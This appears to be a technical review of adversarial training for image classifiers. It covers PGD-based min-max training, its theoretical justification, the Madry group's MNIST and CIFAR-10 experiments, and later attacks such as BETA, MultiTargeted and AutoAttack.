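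*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) uses a form of Danskin's theorem for convex losses, in which the gradient at any single maximizer is a subgradient of φ. A subgradient is the slope of a plane that touches φ at the current parameters and never rises above it. Steps against subgradients converge to the minimum if their size shrinks suitably over time, even though some of them raise the loss. A deep network's loss is not convex in its parameters, so the theory only suggests why training works for deep networks. Cevher remarks that the lack of descent does not seem to matter in practice.

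In the training curves that Mądry and colleagues published, the loss on PGD images fell consistently on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, as we would expect if training steps lower the worst-case loss φ. But the curves span many thousands of updates, so they cannot show that each update lowered φ, and the loss on PGD images is only a lower bound on φ.

### Missed maxima and non-smooth networks

Zigzagging between A and B corrects itself only if the attack finds whichever perturbation currently has the higher loss. Suppose PGD finds A, with a loss of 1.0, and misses B, with a loss of 1.5. A step against A's gradient then raises the true worst-case loss by 3η, even though the two losses are not tied. If PGD keeps missing B, later steps will not correct this, and the true worst-case loss will keep rising while the measured loss falls.

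Mądry and colleagues recognised that PGD may find only a local maximum. They argued that one can restrict the attacker to a smaller set 𝒮′ in which that local maximum is the highest point, and apply Danskin's theorem there. If PGD has found a real adversarial example, the update at least lowers the loss on it. This argument reasonably supports training on the examples PGD finds, but it does not cover perturbations outside 𝒮′. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) notes that the theorem does not strictly apply when the attack is inexact, but that adversarial training still seems to give good robustness, at least against the kind of perturbation used in training.

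Danskin's theorem also assumes a smooth loss, but ReLU units and max-pooling (a layer that keeps only the largest of several neighbouring values) create kinks. Mądry and colleagues argued that these kinks occupy zero volume, so training should never land on one. As with ties, this would be more convincing if the parameters and perturbations were random rather than chosen by optimization.

A more general version of the theorem allows kinks in the loss, as *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) explains, but it still requires at least one true maximizer. At a point that is not a maximizer, the parameter gradient can be zero, and training cannot proceed. For example, suppose a single ReLU unit gives the loss max(0, θδ), with θ = 1 and δ between −1 and 1. The worst case is δ = 1, where the loss and its slope in θ are both 1. If PGD starts at δ = −0.5, the unit is off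 and the slopes in δ and θ are both zero, so neither PGD nor the training step changes anything. In a large network, other units will usually supply some gradient.

### Whether a saddle point exists

Mądry and colleagues call the min-max objective a saddle point problem. In the strict sense, a saddle point is a pair (θ*, δ*) from which neither side gains by moving alone:

$$L(\theta^*, x+\delta, y) \le L(\theta^*, x+\delta^*, y) \le L(\theta, x+\delta^*, y)$$

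If these inequalities hold only for θ and δ close to the pair, the pair is a local Nash equilibrium. A saddle point exists if the loss is convex in θ and concave in δ, and θ and δ both range over closed, bounded, convex sets. For deep networks, the loss is neither convex in θ nor concave in δ, so a saddle point may not exist.

The loss (θ − δ)², with θ and δ both between −1 and 1, is convex in each of them. The trainer wants θ to match δ, while the attacker wants δ as far from θ as possible. One of them can always do better by moving, so there is not even a local equilibrium. The min-max problem still has a solution, because the worst-case loss is (1 + |θ|)², which has its minimum of 1 at θ = 0.

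Adversarial training therefore doesn't need a saddle point, because its guarantee depends only on the worst-case loss at the final parameters. But the attacker must recompute δ as θ changes. If δ stayed fixed at 1, training would move θ to 1, where the training loss is 0 but the worst-case loss is 4.

At the solution θ = 0, the perturbations −1 and 1 tie, with gradients of 2 and −2. Neither gradient is zero, so an update with a fixed step size overshoots. With η = 0.1 and δ = 1, θ moves from 0 to 0.2, and the worst-case loss rises to 1.44. With η = 0.01, it rises only to about 1.04. In Mądry and colleagues' experiments, the loss on adversarial CIFAR-10 images dropped sharply each time they reduced the training step size. Overshooting could have contributed to these drops, although ordinary training shows similar ones because minibatches are random.

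### What convergence proofs assume

The strongest proofs are for linear models, where adversarial training is a convex problem. Every local minimum is then global, so an algorithm that converges finds the lowest possible worst-case loss on the training data. General-purpose convex solvers are inefficient on large problems, so *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training* (2025) rewrites the objective with additional variables. It then solves regression problems as a series of ridge regressions (least squares with a penalty on the squared weights) and classification problems with projected gradient descent. It reports much faster convergence than methods designed for deep learning.

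Mianjy and Arora's result for two-layer networks covers the whole training procedure only if a linear boundary can separate the classes. Guarantees for deeper networks are usually weaker. *Revisiting Outer Optimization in Adversarial Training* found that adversarial training produces larger and more variable parameter gradients than ordinary training. This slows the usual optimizer, stochastic gradient descent with momentum, because its convergence rate depends heavily on the variance. Switching between nearly tied perturbations could be one source of that variance. The paper proposes an optimizer, ENGM, that regulates how much each image contributes to the minibatch gradient, and proves that ENGM's convergence rate does not depend on the variance.

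For non-convex problems, a convergence rate typically describes how quickly the gradient shrinks, but the loss can still be high where the gradient is small. Mądry and colleagues saw small networks trained with PGD converge to predicting the same class for every image.

### Cross-entropy is not classification error

Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, argue, as Mianjy and Arora did, that the attacker maximizes the wrong quantity, which would be a problem even if the inner problem were solved perfectly. Researchers use cross-entropy as a surrogate for classification error, which jumps between 0 and 1 and gives no useful gradient. This makes sense for the trainer, since lowering an upper bound on the error eventually lowers the error too, but the attacker can raise the bound without raising the error.

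Three classes are enough for this to happen. Suppose an image shows a truck, and the attacker can choose between two perturbations:

| Effect of the perturbation | Truck (correct) | Car | Ship | Cross-entropy | Best wrong score minus correct score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spreads the probability | 0.343 | 0.323 | 0.333 | 1.07 | −0.03 |
| Shifts it to one wrong class | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.00 | 0.71 | 0.04 |

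An attacker who maximizes cross-entropy spreads the probability, and the network still answers "truck". Only the perturbation with the lower loss causes an error.

Robey and colleagues write that the surrogate loss can be arbitrarily large while the error remains zero. But with a fixed number of classes K, the top class has a probability of at least 1/K, so the cross-entropy of a correct answer is at most ln K. That is 1.10 for three classes, 2.30 for CIFAR-10 and 6.91 for ImageNet with 1,000 classes. A loss below ln 2, or 0.69, guarantees a correct answer, a loss above ln K guarantees a wrong one, and a loss between these values can occur with either. With two classes the limits are equal, so the objection applies only to three or more classes.

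### Separate objectives for attacker and trainer

Robey and colleagues give the attacker a different objective. A network computes a score z_j for each class and then converts the scores into probabilities. For each wrong class j, the attacker maximizes the margin by which its score exceeds the correct one:

$$\delta^* \in \arg\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} \; \max_{j\ne y} \big[z_j(x+\delta) - z_y(x+\delta)\big]$$

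The ball contains an adversarial example if the largest margin is positive, and none if it is negative. The trainer still minimizes cross-entropy on x + δ*, so the attacker's gain no longer equals the trainer's loss and the game is non-zero-sum.

Their attack, BETA (Best Targeted Attack), runs a separate search for each wrong class and keeps the perturbation with the largest margin. On CIFAR-10, this takes nine searches instead of one. Each search uses a standard optimizer and projects the perturbation back into the ball after every step. The guarantee holds only if the attack finds the true largest margin, which gradient steps may miss, just as PGD may miss the highest loss.

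The change also means that Danskin's theorem no longer justifies the training step. BETA training still holds the perturbation δ* fixed while updating θ. The theorem justifies this when δ* maximizes the same loss that training minimizes, because a small shift in δ* then has no first-order effect on the loss. When δ* maximizes the margin instead, a shift can change the cross-entropy, and the update ignores this.

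Robey and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8 on a 0 to 255 scale. They tested the best checkpoint, chosen on held-out images, and the last one. APGD in the table is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size:

| Training attack | Checkpoint | Clean accuracy (%) | PGD, 40 steps | BETA, 10 steps | APGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | Best | 83.7 | 45.9 | 43.6 | 44.4 |
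| PGD, 10 steps | Last | 83.2 | 39.5 | 40.2 | 42.6 |
| BETA, 10 steps | Best | 85.4 | 45.2 | 44.5 | 44.3 |
| BETA, 10 steps | Last | 85.3 | 45.0 | 44.4 | 44.1 |
| BETA, 20 steps | Best | 82.1 | 49.2 | 46.9 | 45.3 |
| BETA, 20 steps | Last | 81.7 | 48.7 | 45.9 | 45.3 |

Measured robust accuracy is an upper bound, so the lowest figure in each row is the one to compare. At the best checkpoint, training with 10 steps of BETA gives robust accuracy only 0.7 points higher than training with 10 steps of PGD, and it uses about nine times as many attack steps. At the last checkpoint the gap is 4.7 points, because the PGD-trained network lost robustness late in training, which is known as robust overfitting. Robey and colleagues attribute this overfitting to the surrogate loss, but their experiment also gave the attacker many more searches per image, so it does not isolate the effect of the loss.

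The table also shows roughly how much testing with cross-entropy can overstate robustness. On the best PGD-trained checkpoint, 40 steps of PGD overstated it by at least 2.3 points compared with 10 steps of BETA. On nine of the most robust CIFAR-10 networks of the time, a 30-step BETA attack came within 0.03 to 0.17 points of AutoAttack, which used more steps and five restarts. But AutoAttack already included a targeted version of APGD, and with the same 30 steps this attack matched or slightly beat BETA on all nine networks. Testers therefore already had an attack about as strong as BETA, which showed that a standard optimizer is enough to reach that strength.

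## The MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks trained against PGD

In 2017, Mądry and colleagues measured how robust networks become when trained against PGD, which the theory does not determine. Their MNIST network was 89.3% accurate under the strongest attack they tried, and their best CIFAR-10 network was 45.8% accurate.

### How they trained the networks

| Setting | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbation limit ε | 0.3 on a 0 to 1 scale | 8 on a 0 to 255 scale |
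| Attack steps in training | 40 | 7 |
| Size of each step | 0.01 | 2 |
| Farthest the steps can move a pixel | 0.4 | 14 |
| Width of the ball | 0.6 | 16 |
| Gradient computations per update | 41 | 8 |

The MNIST network has two convolutional layers with 32 and 64 filters, each followed by max-pooling, and a fully connected layer of 1,024 units. The CIFAR-10 networks are a ResNet, which is a deep convolutional network with shortcut connections between layers, and a version of it with layers ten times wider.

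Madry et al. trained only on the attacked version of each image. The min-max objective needs no separate term for the clean image because δ = 0 is an allowed perturbation, so a network with a low worst-case loss also does well on clean images. Training on a mixture of clean and attacked images would change the objective by giving extra weight to clean accuracy.

PGD ran from one random start per image in each pass through the training set. Twenty starts would have raised the number of gradient computations per MNIST update from 41 to 801, and much of that search would have been wasted because the parameters change before the next pass.

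The steps cannot cross the whole ball in either case. On CIFAR-10, a pixel that starts at a random point has a one in eight chance of being more than 14 away from a given edge, which is too far for the steps to reach. On MNIST, the shortfall affects only grey pixels, though it looks larger. A black pixel can vary only between 0 and 0.3, and a white one between 0.7 and 1, and forty steps are enough to cross either range.

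Shafahi, Xu and colleagues report in *Adversarial Training for Free!* (2019) that training the wide CIFAR-10 network against 7-step PGD took 5,418 minutes, or almost four days, compared with 780 minutes for ordinary training. PGD training therefore took 6.9 times as long. Counting gradient computations gives an expected factor of eight, with seven for the attack steps and one for the weight update. *Fast is better than free* (2020) estimates a factor of seven because it leaves out the gradient for the weight update.

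### Accuracy under attack

For MNIST, all attacks used ε = 0.3 on a 0 to 1 scale:

| Attack on the MNIST network | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 98.8 |
| FGSM | 95.6 |
| PGD, 40 steps | 93.2 |
| PGD, 100 steps | 91.8 |
| PGD, 40 steps, 20 restarts | 90.4 |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 restarts | 89.3 |

The same architecture trained on clean images had 99.2% clean accuracy but only 6.4% accuracy under FGSM. Adversarial training on MNIST therefore lowered clean accuracy by 0.4 points.

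Using 20 restarts of the 40-step attack fooled the network on another 2.8% of the test images, so on some images the starting point decides whether PGD succeeds. This effect is larger than the earlier experiment with 100,000 starts would suggest, but that experiment covered only five MNIST images. Later attacks have done only slightly better. On the group's public leaderboard, *mnist challenge* (2017), the best white-box attack on a released network trained in the same way left it with 88.00% accuracy in 2021.

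For CIFAR-10, all attacks used ε = 8 on a 0 to 255 scale, and all three networks have the wide architecture:

| Training images | Clean accuracy (%) | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 95.2 | 32.7 | 4.1 | 3.5 |
| FGSM | 90.3 | 95.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| PGD, 7 steps | 87.3 | 56.1 | 50.0 | 45.8 |

In a test that used only FGSM, the FGSM-trained network would have ranked first by 39 points. Under PGD, it did even worse than the network trained on clean images. It also classified FGSM images more accurately than clean ones, which Mądry and colleagues attribute to label leaking. Researchers took several more years to work out why accuracy under PGD collapses to 0.0% after such training.

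The PGD-trained network lost 7.9 points of clean accuracy and still misclassified more than half of the attacked images. Mądry and colleagues called this "still far from satisfactory", and later networks have done much better.

Shafahi and colleagues reproduced the 45.8% when they attacked the released network with 20 steps. They measured 45.3% with 100 steps and 45.5% with 20 steps and ten restarts. The *cifar10 challenge* leaderboard (2017) lists 47.04% under 20 steps for a second network that Madry's group trained, so differences of about a percentage point between two such networks may be due to chance.

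Mądry and colleagues also ran PGD on the difference between the correct class's score and the best wrong score, which avoids the mismatch between cross-entropy and classification error. This attack was slightly weaker on both datasets. The MNIST network had 94.0% accuracy after 40 steps, and the CIFAR-10 network had 46.8% after 30.

### Why robustness needs a larger network

A robust network has to put the whole ball around each image on the right side of its decision boundary, not just the image itself. This can require a more complicated boundary than classifying the images correctly does.

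Suppose images have only two pixels, with unrestricted brightness, so each image is a point in the plane. Two images of class A are at (0, 1) and (2, 1), and one image of class B is at (1, 0.8). The horizontal line at height 0.9 separates the classes. With ε = 0.3, each image becomes a square that extends 0.3 from it horizontally and vertically, and the line cuts through all three squares. No other straight line can separate the squares either. The point (1, 1) is in B's square, but it is halfway between the two A images, so any line with both A images on one side has (1, 1) on that side too. The squares are 0.4 apart, however, so a boundary that bends over B's square can separate them.

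The capacity experiments fit this argument. For MNIST, Madry and colleagues started with a network that had two convolutional layers, with 2 and 4 filters, and a fully connected layer of 64 units. They doubled these numbers four times to reach the size of the main network. The smallest networks could learn to classify clean digits, but when trained against PGD they predicted the same digit for every image.

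A network that gives each of the ten digits a probability of 0.1, whatever the image, has a loss of ln 10, or 2.30, and no attacker can raise it. A small network that does distinguish the digits can have a worst-case loss above 2.30 if its decision boundaries cut through most of the balls. The constant prediction is then the better solution to the min-max problem.

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, read the published plot as a sharp transition. Robust accuracy jumps from roughly 10% to roughly 90% at around 200,000 parameters, and reaches about 95% at around 3 million. (The last figure is slightly high, since the main network has 93.2% under 40 steps.)

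They also offer a theory of why size matters. Fitting n training examples takes about n parameters, but they prove that fitting them smoothly takes about nd, where d is the dimension of the data. More exactly, any function with p parameters that fits the data more closely than the noise in the labels allows must have a steepest slope of at least about

$$\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

The theorem requires the data to satisfy a geometric condition called isoperimetry, under which a smooth function takes nearly the same value on most inputs. MNIST has n = 60,000 training images, each with 784 pixels, but the images vary in far fewer than 784 independent ways. If their effective dimension is between 15 and 150, the theory predicts a minimum of one to ten million parameters. In the plot, the minimum appears to be between 200,000 and 3 million.

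Bubeck and Sellke call the comparison highly speculative, with good reason. Their theorem concerns Euclidean distance and the fit to the training data, whereas the experiment measured accuracy on test images perturbed within an ℓ∞ ball. The range for d is wide enough to be consistent with many results. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) argues that a number of parameters proportional to n may also be enough.

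On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues compared the two widths, both trained against PGD with ε = 8 on a 0 to 255 scale:

| Measure | ResNet | Ten times wider |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy (%) | 79.4 | 87.3 |
| Accuracy under FGSM (%) | 51.7 | 56.1 |
| Accuracy under PGD, 20 steps (%) | 43.7 | 45.8 |
| Average loss on attacked training images | 1.11 | 0.022 |

The min-max loss, measured with PGD on the training images, fell by a factor of 50, but accuracy under PGD on test images rose by only 2.1 points. A misclassified image has a loss of at least ln 2, so an average loss of 0.022 means that the wide network misclassified at most about 3% of the training images under PGD. It misclassified 50% of the test images under the same 7-step attack. The wide network had enough capacity to fit the attacked training images almost perfectly, so its remaining weakness was that this robustness generalized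 poorly to new images. On MNIST, by contrast, whether PGD training worked at all depended on capacity.

Extra width also helped a little without adversarial training, raising the accuracy of CIFAR-10 networks from 27.5% to 32.7% under FGSM and from 0.8% to 3.5% under 20-step PGD. Borji (2022), in *Overparametrization improves robustness against adversarial attacks*, found a similar trend across 26 small convolutional networks with about 10,000 to a million parameters, all trained on clean images. The gains levelled off, and some larger networks were less robust than smaller ones. The trend weakened when he divided each network's results by its clean accuracy, so part of it came from larger networks being more accurate in general.

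### Attacks transferred from other networks

Mądry and colleagues computed adversarial images on one network and tried them on another with different initial parameters. These are the results for wide CIFAR-10 networks under 7-step PGD with ε = 8 on a 0 to 255 scale:

| Accuracy of the target (%) | Source trained on clean images | Source trained on FGSM | Source trained on PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
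| Target trained on clean images | 0.0 | 51.3 | 79.7 |
| Target trained on FGSM | 56.5 | 0.0 | 71.6 |
| Target trained on PGD | 86.0 | 86.3 | 64.2 |

Adversarial images made on an ordinary network hardly affected the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network, which has a clean accuracy of 87.3%. Images made on a separate PGD-trained network were much more effective and reduced accuracy to 64.2%, compared with 45.8% under a white-box attack. On MNIST, accuracy was 95.4% on the most harmful transferred images and 89.3% under the best white-box attack. Transferred images did less harm than white-box attacks on both networks, so both pass this basic check for gradient masking.

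Madry et al. concluded that adversarial images transfer less between networks with more capacity and between networks trained against a stronger attack. The second claim is well supported. Accuracy was 0.0% on PGD images transferred between two ordinary wide networks and 64.2% on those transferred between two PGD-trained ones.

The evidence that more capacity helps against transferred attacks is mixed. On MNIST, doubling the width of ordinary networks raised accuracy on transferred PGD images from 26.0% to 35.0%. On CIFAR-10, making PGD-trained networks ten times wider raised it from 57.7% to 64.2%, but clean accuracy rose more. As a result, the attack lowered the wider network's accuracy by 23.1 points, compared with 21.7 for the narrower one.

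### Beyond the perturbations used in training

To test other values of ε, Mądry and colleagues used 100 steps of size 2.5ε/100. These add up to 2.5ε, which is enough to cross the ball from any start. Both networks were at least as accurate at smaller values of ε as at the one used in training. At larger values, the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy declined gradually, but the MNIST network's accuracy dropped sharply soon after ε passed 0.3 on a 0 to 1 pixel scale.

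Madry et al. also tested attacks that limited the Euclidean length of the perturbation instead of the change to each pixel. The MNIST network seemed robust, since PGD failed to find adversarial examples even at a length of 4.5. But a perturbation of that length can turn 20 black pixels white, which may be enough to change what digit a person sees. A later version of the paper therefore withdrew the claim of robustness and added an attack that uses only the network's answers, not its gradients. This attack found much shorter perturbations that worked. PGD had missed them because it relied on misleading gradients, though the network was still more robust than an ordinary one.

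*Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* reports that the network is easier to fool than networks with no defence if the attacker may change a few pixels by any amount.

### Three thresholding filters

The MNIST network was small enough for Mądry and colleagues to inspect its parameters. Of the 32 filters in the first layer, it used only three, and each of those had a single nonzero weight. A convolutional filter normally combines neighbouring pixels, but a filter with one weight just rescales the image. Together with the bias and the ReLU that follow, it computes

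$$\mathrm{ReLU}(\alpha x - \beta)$$

for each pixel x. The output is zero until the pixel's brightness passes β/α and rises in a straight line after that. The first layer had therefore turned the image into three copies with different brightness thresholds.

Suppose a filter has α = 1 and β = 0.3. An attacker with ε = 0.3 on a 0 to 1 scale can raise a black pixel to 0.3 at most, so the filter's output stays at zero. The attacker therefore gains nothing by changing the black background, which makes up most of a digit image. In an ordinary network, the attacker could add up small effects from all those pixels.

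One threshold does not protect white pixels, because lowering a pixel from 1 to 0.7 reduces this filter's output from 0.7 to 0.4. But the next layer could subtract a copy with its threshold at 0.7:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.3) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.7)$$

This is 0 for every pixel below 0.3, and 0.4 for every pixel above 0.7, so small changes to black or white pixels have no effect. The group did not report whether the trained network combined its three copies this way.

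Thresholding also accounts for the network's odd behaviour outside its training conditions. Once ε exceeds a threshold, the attacker can push the whole background past it, which would explain the sharp drop in accuracy beyond 0.3. Larger changes to a few pixels also pass the threshold. Below the threshold, the gradient is zero, so it gives PGD no direction for changing a dark pixel, even when a larger change to that pixel would fool the network. Mądry and colleagues suggest this is probably why PGD overestimated robustness to perturbations of limited Euclidean length.

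Madry et al. also found that the MNIST network's second-layer weights were sparser than those of an ordinary network, and that its output layer had very uneven biases for the ten digits. Two networks trained from different initial parameters had similar biases, perhaps because some digits are easier to attack and the network learns to predict them less readily.

It is less clear how much of the robustness comes from thresholding. Madry et al. tried to build these features into a network by hand, without adversarial training, and PGD fooled the resulting network on every test image. But Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, report that rounding each pixel to black or white makes MNIST networks similarly robust without adversarial training. *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* likewise finds that the PGD-trained network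 is not much better than such rounding.

The two results can both be true. Rounding at 0.5 removes every change of up to 0.3 to a black or white pixel, whereas a single ReLU threshold does not remove changes to white pixels. This difference may explain the results, but that is a guess without a description of the handmade networks. Either way, adversarial training found a working solution that the researchers had not managed to design by hand, though a simple preprocessing step comes close to it.

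Neither solution suits photographs. Digits remain recognizable after thresholding because nearly all their information lies in which pixels have ink, and black and white are much further apart than 2ε. In a CIFAR-10 image, brightness varies continuously, and small differences in shade can mark the edge of a wing or an ear. A threshold at 128 on a 0 to 255 scale would erase the difference between 130 and 250, and an attacker with ε = 8 could push any value within 8 of the threshold across it. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that this may be why white-box robustness on MNIST has been hard to extend to ImageNet.

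## Attacks on PGD-trained networks since 2017

Madry and colleagues conjectured that no attack using only the loss and its gradients would do much better than PGD. In 2017 they set up two public challenges inviting other researchers to beat it.

### The public challenges

The group trained one network on MNIST and one on CIFAR-10. They released the code and architecture but kept the weights secret. Anyone could submit a perturbed copy of the 10,000 test images, with ε = 0.3 on a 0 to 1 scale for MNIST and ε = 8 on a 0 to 255 scale for CIFAR-10. The group checked that the attack was valid and reported the network's accuracy. They had also published a cryptographic fingerprint of each weight file, so they could not swap the network later without anyone noticing.

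While the weights were secret, competitors had to rely on transfer attacks. A neural network trained to generate perturbations produced the lowest accuracy on the *mnist challenge* leaderboard from that period, 92.76%. On CIFAR-10, images computed on the group's public PGD-trained network reduced the secret network's accuracy to 63.39%, according to the *cifar10 challenge* page.

The group released the weights in late 2017 and opened white-box leaderboards. Two later attacks changed PGD's target or starting points. Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, introduced MultiTargeted, which runs a separate search for each wrong class. Tashiro, Song and Ermon (2020), in *Output Diversified Initialization for Adversarial Attacks*, chose starting points that make the network's outputs differ as much as possible.

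| White-box attack | MNIST accuracy (%), ε = 0.3 on a 0 to 1 scale | CIFAR-10 accuracy (%), ε = 8 on a 0 to 255 scale |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, one start | 92.52 | 47.04 |
| PGD with restarts (50 on MNIST, 10 on CIFAR-10) | 89.62 | 45.21 |
| MultiTargeted, 2019 | 88.36 | 44.03 |
| Output Diversified Initialization, 2020 | 88.13 | 44.00 |
| Guided Local Attack, 2021 | 88.00 | not listed |

On both datasets, restarting ordinary PGD accounts for about 60% of the total fall in accuracy. New attacks lowered accuracy by another 1.6 points on MNIST and 1.2 on CIFAR-10. The organizers stopped accepting MNIST submissions in May 2022. Each leaderboard entry is a single attack, so combining the submissions image by image would probably give slightly lower accuracy.

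*There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks* (2019) treated the released networks as black boxes and used their outputs to estimate the signs of the gradient. This attack reduced accuracy to 91.47% on MNIST and 47.16% on CIFAR-10, with an average of 233 and 569 queries per successful image, respectively. The CIFAR-10 accuracy is almost as low as under one run of PGD with full access to the network. If the attacker can query the network, keeping the weights secret therefore gives much less protection than one would expect from the 63.39%.

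### Why PGD can miss an easy target

Gowal and colleagues use a one-dimensional example to show how PGD can fail even on a linear model. The correct class always scores 0, and two wrong classes score −1 + 0.8δ and −1 − 1.2δ, where δ is between −1 and 1. At δ = 1 the first wrong class reaches −0.2, still below the correct class, but at δ = −1 the second reaches 0.2, so the model misclassifies the input.

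An attacker who maximizes the best wrong score climbs a V-shaped curve with its lowest point at δ = 0. An attack that starts to the right of 0 ends at δ = 1 and fails. One random start succeeds half the time, and two succeed 75% of the time. Running one search for each wrong class always succeeds, and Gowal and colleagues proved that this holds for every linear model with a convex set of perturbations. In a million random linear classifiers with three classes, ordinary PGD with two starts succeeded on 96.16% of the inputs that could be attacked. BETA, the attack Robey and colleagues proposed in 2023, also searches once per wrong class.

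Gowal and colleagues also tuned ordinary PGD, and it reduced the MNIST network to 88.21%, slightly below their own MultiTargeted attack. The usual settings (signed steps of about ε/10 on the cross-entropy loss) had been suboptimal on every network they tested over the previous year. They usually began with three changes:

- Adam, an optimizer that scales each pixel's step by its recent gradients
- the margin between the best wrong score and the correct one as the loss
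- a step size that starts at 0.1 and falls tenfold halfway through the attack and again at three quarters

This result favours the conjecture. The default version of PGD missed adversarial examples on MNIST, but the gradients contained enough information to find them.

### Nine defences from 2018

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a machine learning conference, for *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. All nine claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven depended on gradients that were missing, random or numerically useless, and the three researchers had a way around each problem:

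- **Missing or incorrect gradients.** A defence might pass the image through a denoising filter that has no useful gradient but changes the image very little. The attacker runs the filter normally on the forward pass and treats it as if it did nothing on the backward pass. They called this Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA).
- **Random gradients.** If the defence transforms each image at random, the attacker averages the gradient over many draws.
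- **Exploding or vanishing gradients.** Some defences run the image through a long optimization loop before classifying it. The attacker rewrites the input in terms of other variables, so that he no longer has to differentiate through the loop.

Athalye and colleagues attacked nine defences. Six fell to between 0% and 9% accuracy within the perturbation limits claimed for them, and a seventh fell to 55%. The other two were forms of adversarial training. One of these, the network that Madry's group had trained against PGD, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031 on a 0 to 1 scale (about 8 on a 0 to 255 scale), and Athalye and colleagues found nothing that invalidated the group's claims.

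Their attacks took between 100 and 10,000 gradient steps, so this is good evidence that PGD training had not simply broken gradient descent.

### The four parts of AutoAttack

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a test designed to need no tuning for each new defence. It runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as robust only if all four fail.

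**Step-size control.** Auto-PGD (APGD) starts with steps of 2ε, which can cross the whole ball, and shrinks them when progress stalls. In a run of 100 steps, it checks progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss has not improved since the last check and the step size was not halved at that check. After each halving, it returns to the best point found so far. Each step also keeps part of the previous step's direction.

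In the earlier one-dimensional example, where the loss is 1 + δ − 1.2δ², PGD with steps of 0.25 alternated forever between 0.25 and 0.5. Only half of those steps raise the loss, so APGD would halve the step size and go back to 0.5. The next step would reach 0.375, which is closer to the peak at 0.417.

**A loss unaffected by scale.** If a network multiplies all its class scores by 100, its answers stay the same, but the probability on the correct class can get so close to 1 that the computer rounds the cross-entropy gradient to zero. Croce and Hein therefore divide the margin by another difference between scores:

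$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y) = -\frac{z_y - \max_{j\ne y} z_j}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}}$$

Here z_π1 and z_π3 are the highest and third-highest scores. If the correct class scores 4 and the others score 3 and 1, the loss is −1/3, and multiplying every score by 100 does not change it. AutoAttack runs APGD once with cross-entropy and once for each of nine wrong classes with a targeted version of this loss. On one CIFAR-10 defence at ε = 0.031 on a 0 to 1 scale, accuracy was 79.67% under APGD with cross-entropy and 41.16% under APGD with the targeted loss.

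The other two attacks already existed. One of them, the boundary attack FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the network's prediction, instead of the highest loss inside a fixed ball. It approximates the boundary between the correct class and a target class as flat, moves towards it, and repeats. The attack succeeds if the perturbation it finds is no larger than ε.

Square Attack changes randomly chosen square patches of the image and keeps each change that moves the network's scores towards a misclassification. It makes up to 5,000 queries to the network. Because it uses no gradients, a flat loss around the image does not stop the attack the way it stops PGD.

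### What the small gap supports

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on the two challenge networks:

| Accuracy (%) | MNIST, ε = 0.3 on a 0 to 1 scale | CIFAR-10, ε = 8 on a 0 to 255 scale |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 98.53 | 87.14 |
| APGD, cross-entropy | 90.57 | 44.75 |
| APGD, targeted loss | 90.57 | 44.28 |
| FAB, targeted | 93.69 | 44.75 |
| Square Attack | 88.56 | 53.10 |
| All four combined | 88.50 | 44.04 |

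The 45.8% figure in the 2017 paper is for a different CIFAR-10 network that Madry's group trained in the same way. The comparable PGD figure for the challenge network is 47.04%, so the gap is 3.0 points rather than 1.8.

That drop is small for the field. AutoAttack found lower accuracy than published for all but one of 49 networks, by more than 10 points in 13 cases and more than 30 in eight. Seven of the CIFAR-10 networks tested at ε = 8 had published accuracies above 47.04% but scored below 44.04% under AutoAttack. One of them fell from 66.9% to 26.93%.

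The CIFAR-10 network's accuracies under the three gradient-based attacks are also within half a point of each other, although the attacks use different losses and one searches for the decision boundary. Combining all four attacks lowers accuracy by only 0.24 points compared with the strongest single attack, so they fail on nearly the same images. If PGD had missed many adversarial examples that other gradient methods could reach, these attacks should have found more of them.

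The evidence is weaker for attackers who do not use gradients. Square Attack did nine points worse than APGD on CIFAR-10, so it may have found little that APGD missed only because it is a weak attack there. On MNIST it was the best of the four attacks by two points, probably because of the network's thresholding filters, though the tuned PGD of Gowal and colleagues reduced accuracy slightly further.

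These figures are only upper bounds on robust accuracy. Croce and Hein report a proven lower bound of 93.32% for an MNIST network that another group had trained to make such proofs possible, and AutoAttack reduced that network's accuracy to 93.96%. They give no proven bound for the PGD-trained networks, whose true robust accuracy could be well below the lowest accuracy measured under any attack.

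### Changes outside the training ball

The conjecture concerns the perturbations allowed during training. For the CIFAR-10 network, these could change every colour value by up to 8 on a 0 to 255 scale. An attacker might instead have to keep the perturbation's Euclidean (ℓ2) length below 0.5, with colour values measured from 0 to 1. On the 0 to 255 scale, that limit allows a change of about 128 to a single colour value, 16 times the ℓ∞ limit, but only about 2.3 to each value if the change is spread evenly over all 3,072. Each limit allows perturbations that the other forbids, so robustness under one does not guarantee robustness under the other. Athalye and colleagues had already noted in 2018 that training only on ℓ∞ perturbations gives limited robustness under other measures.

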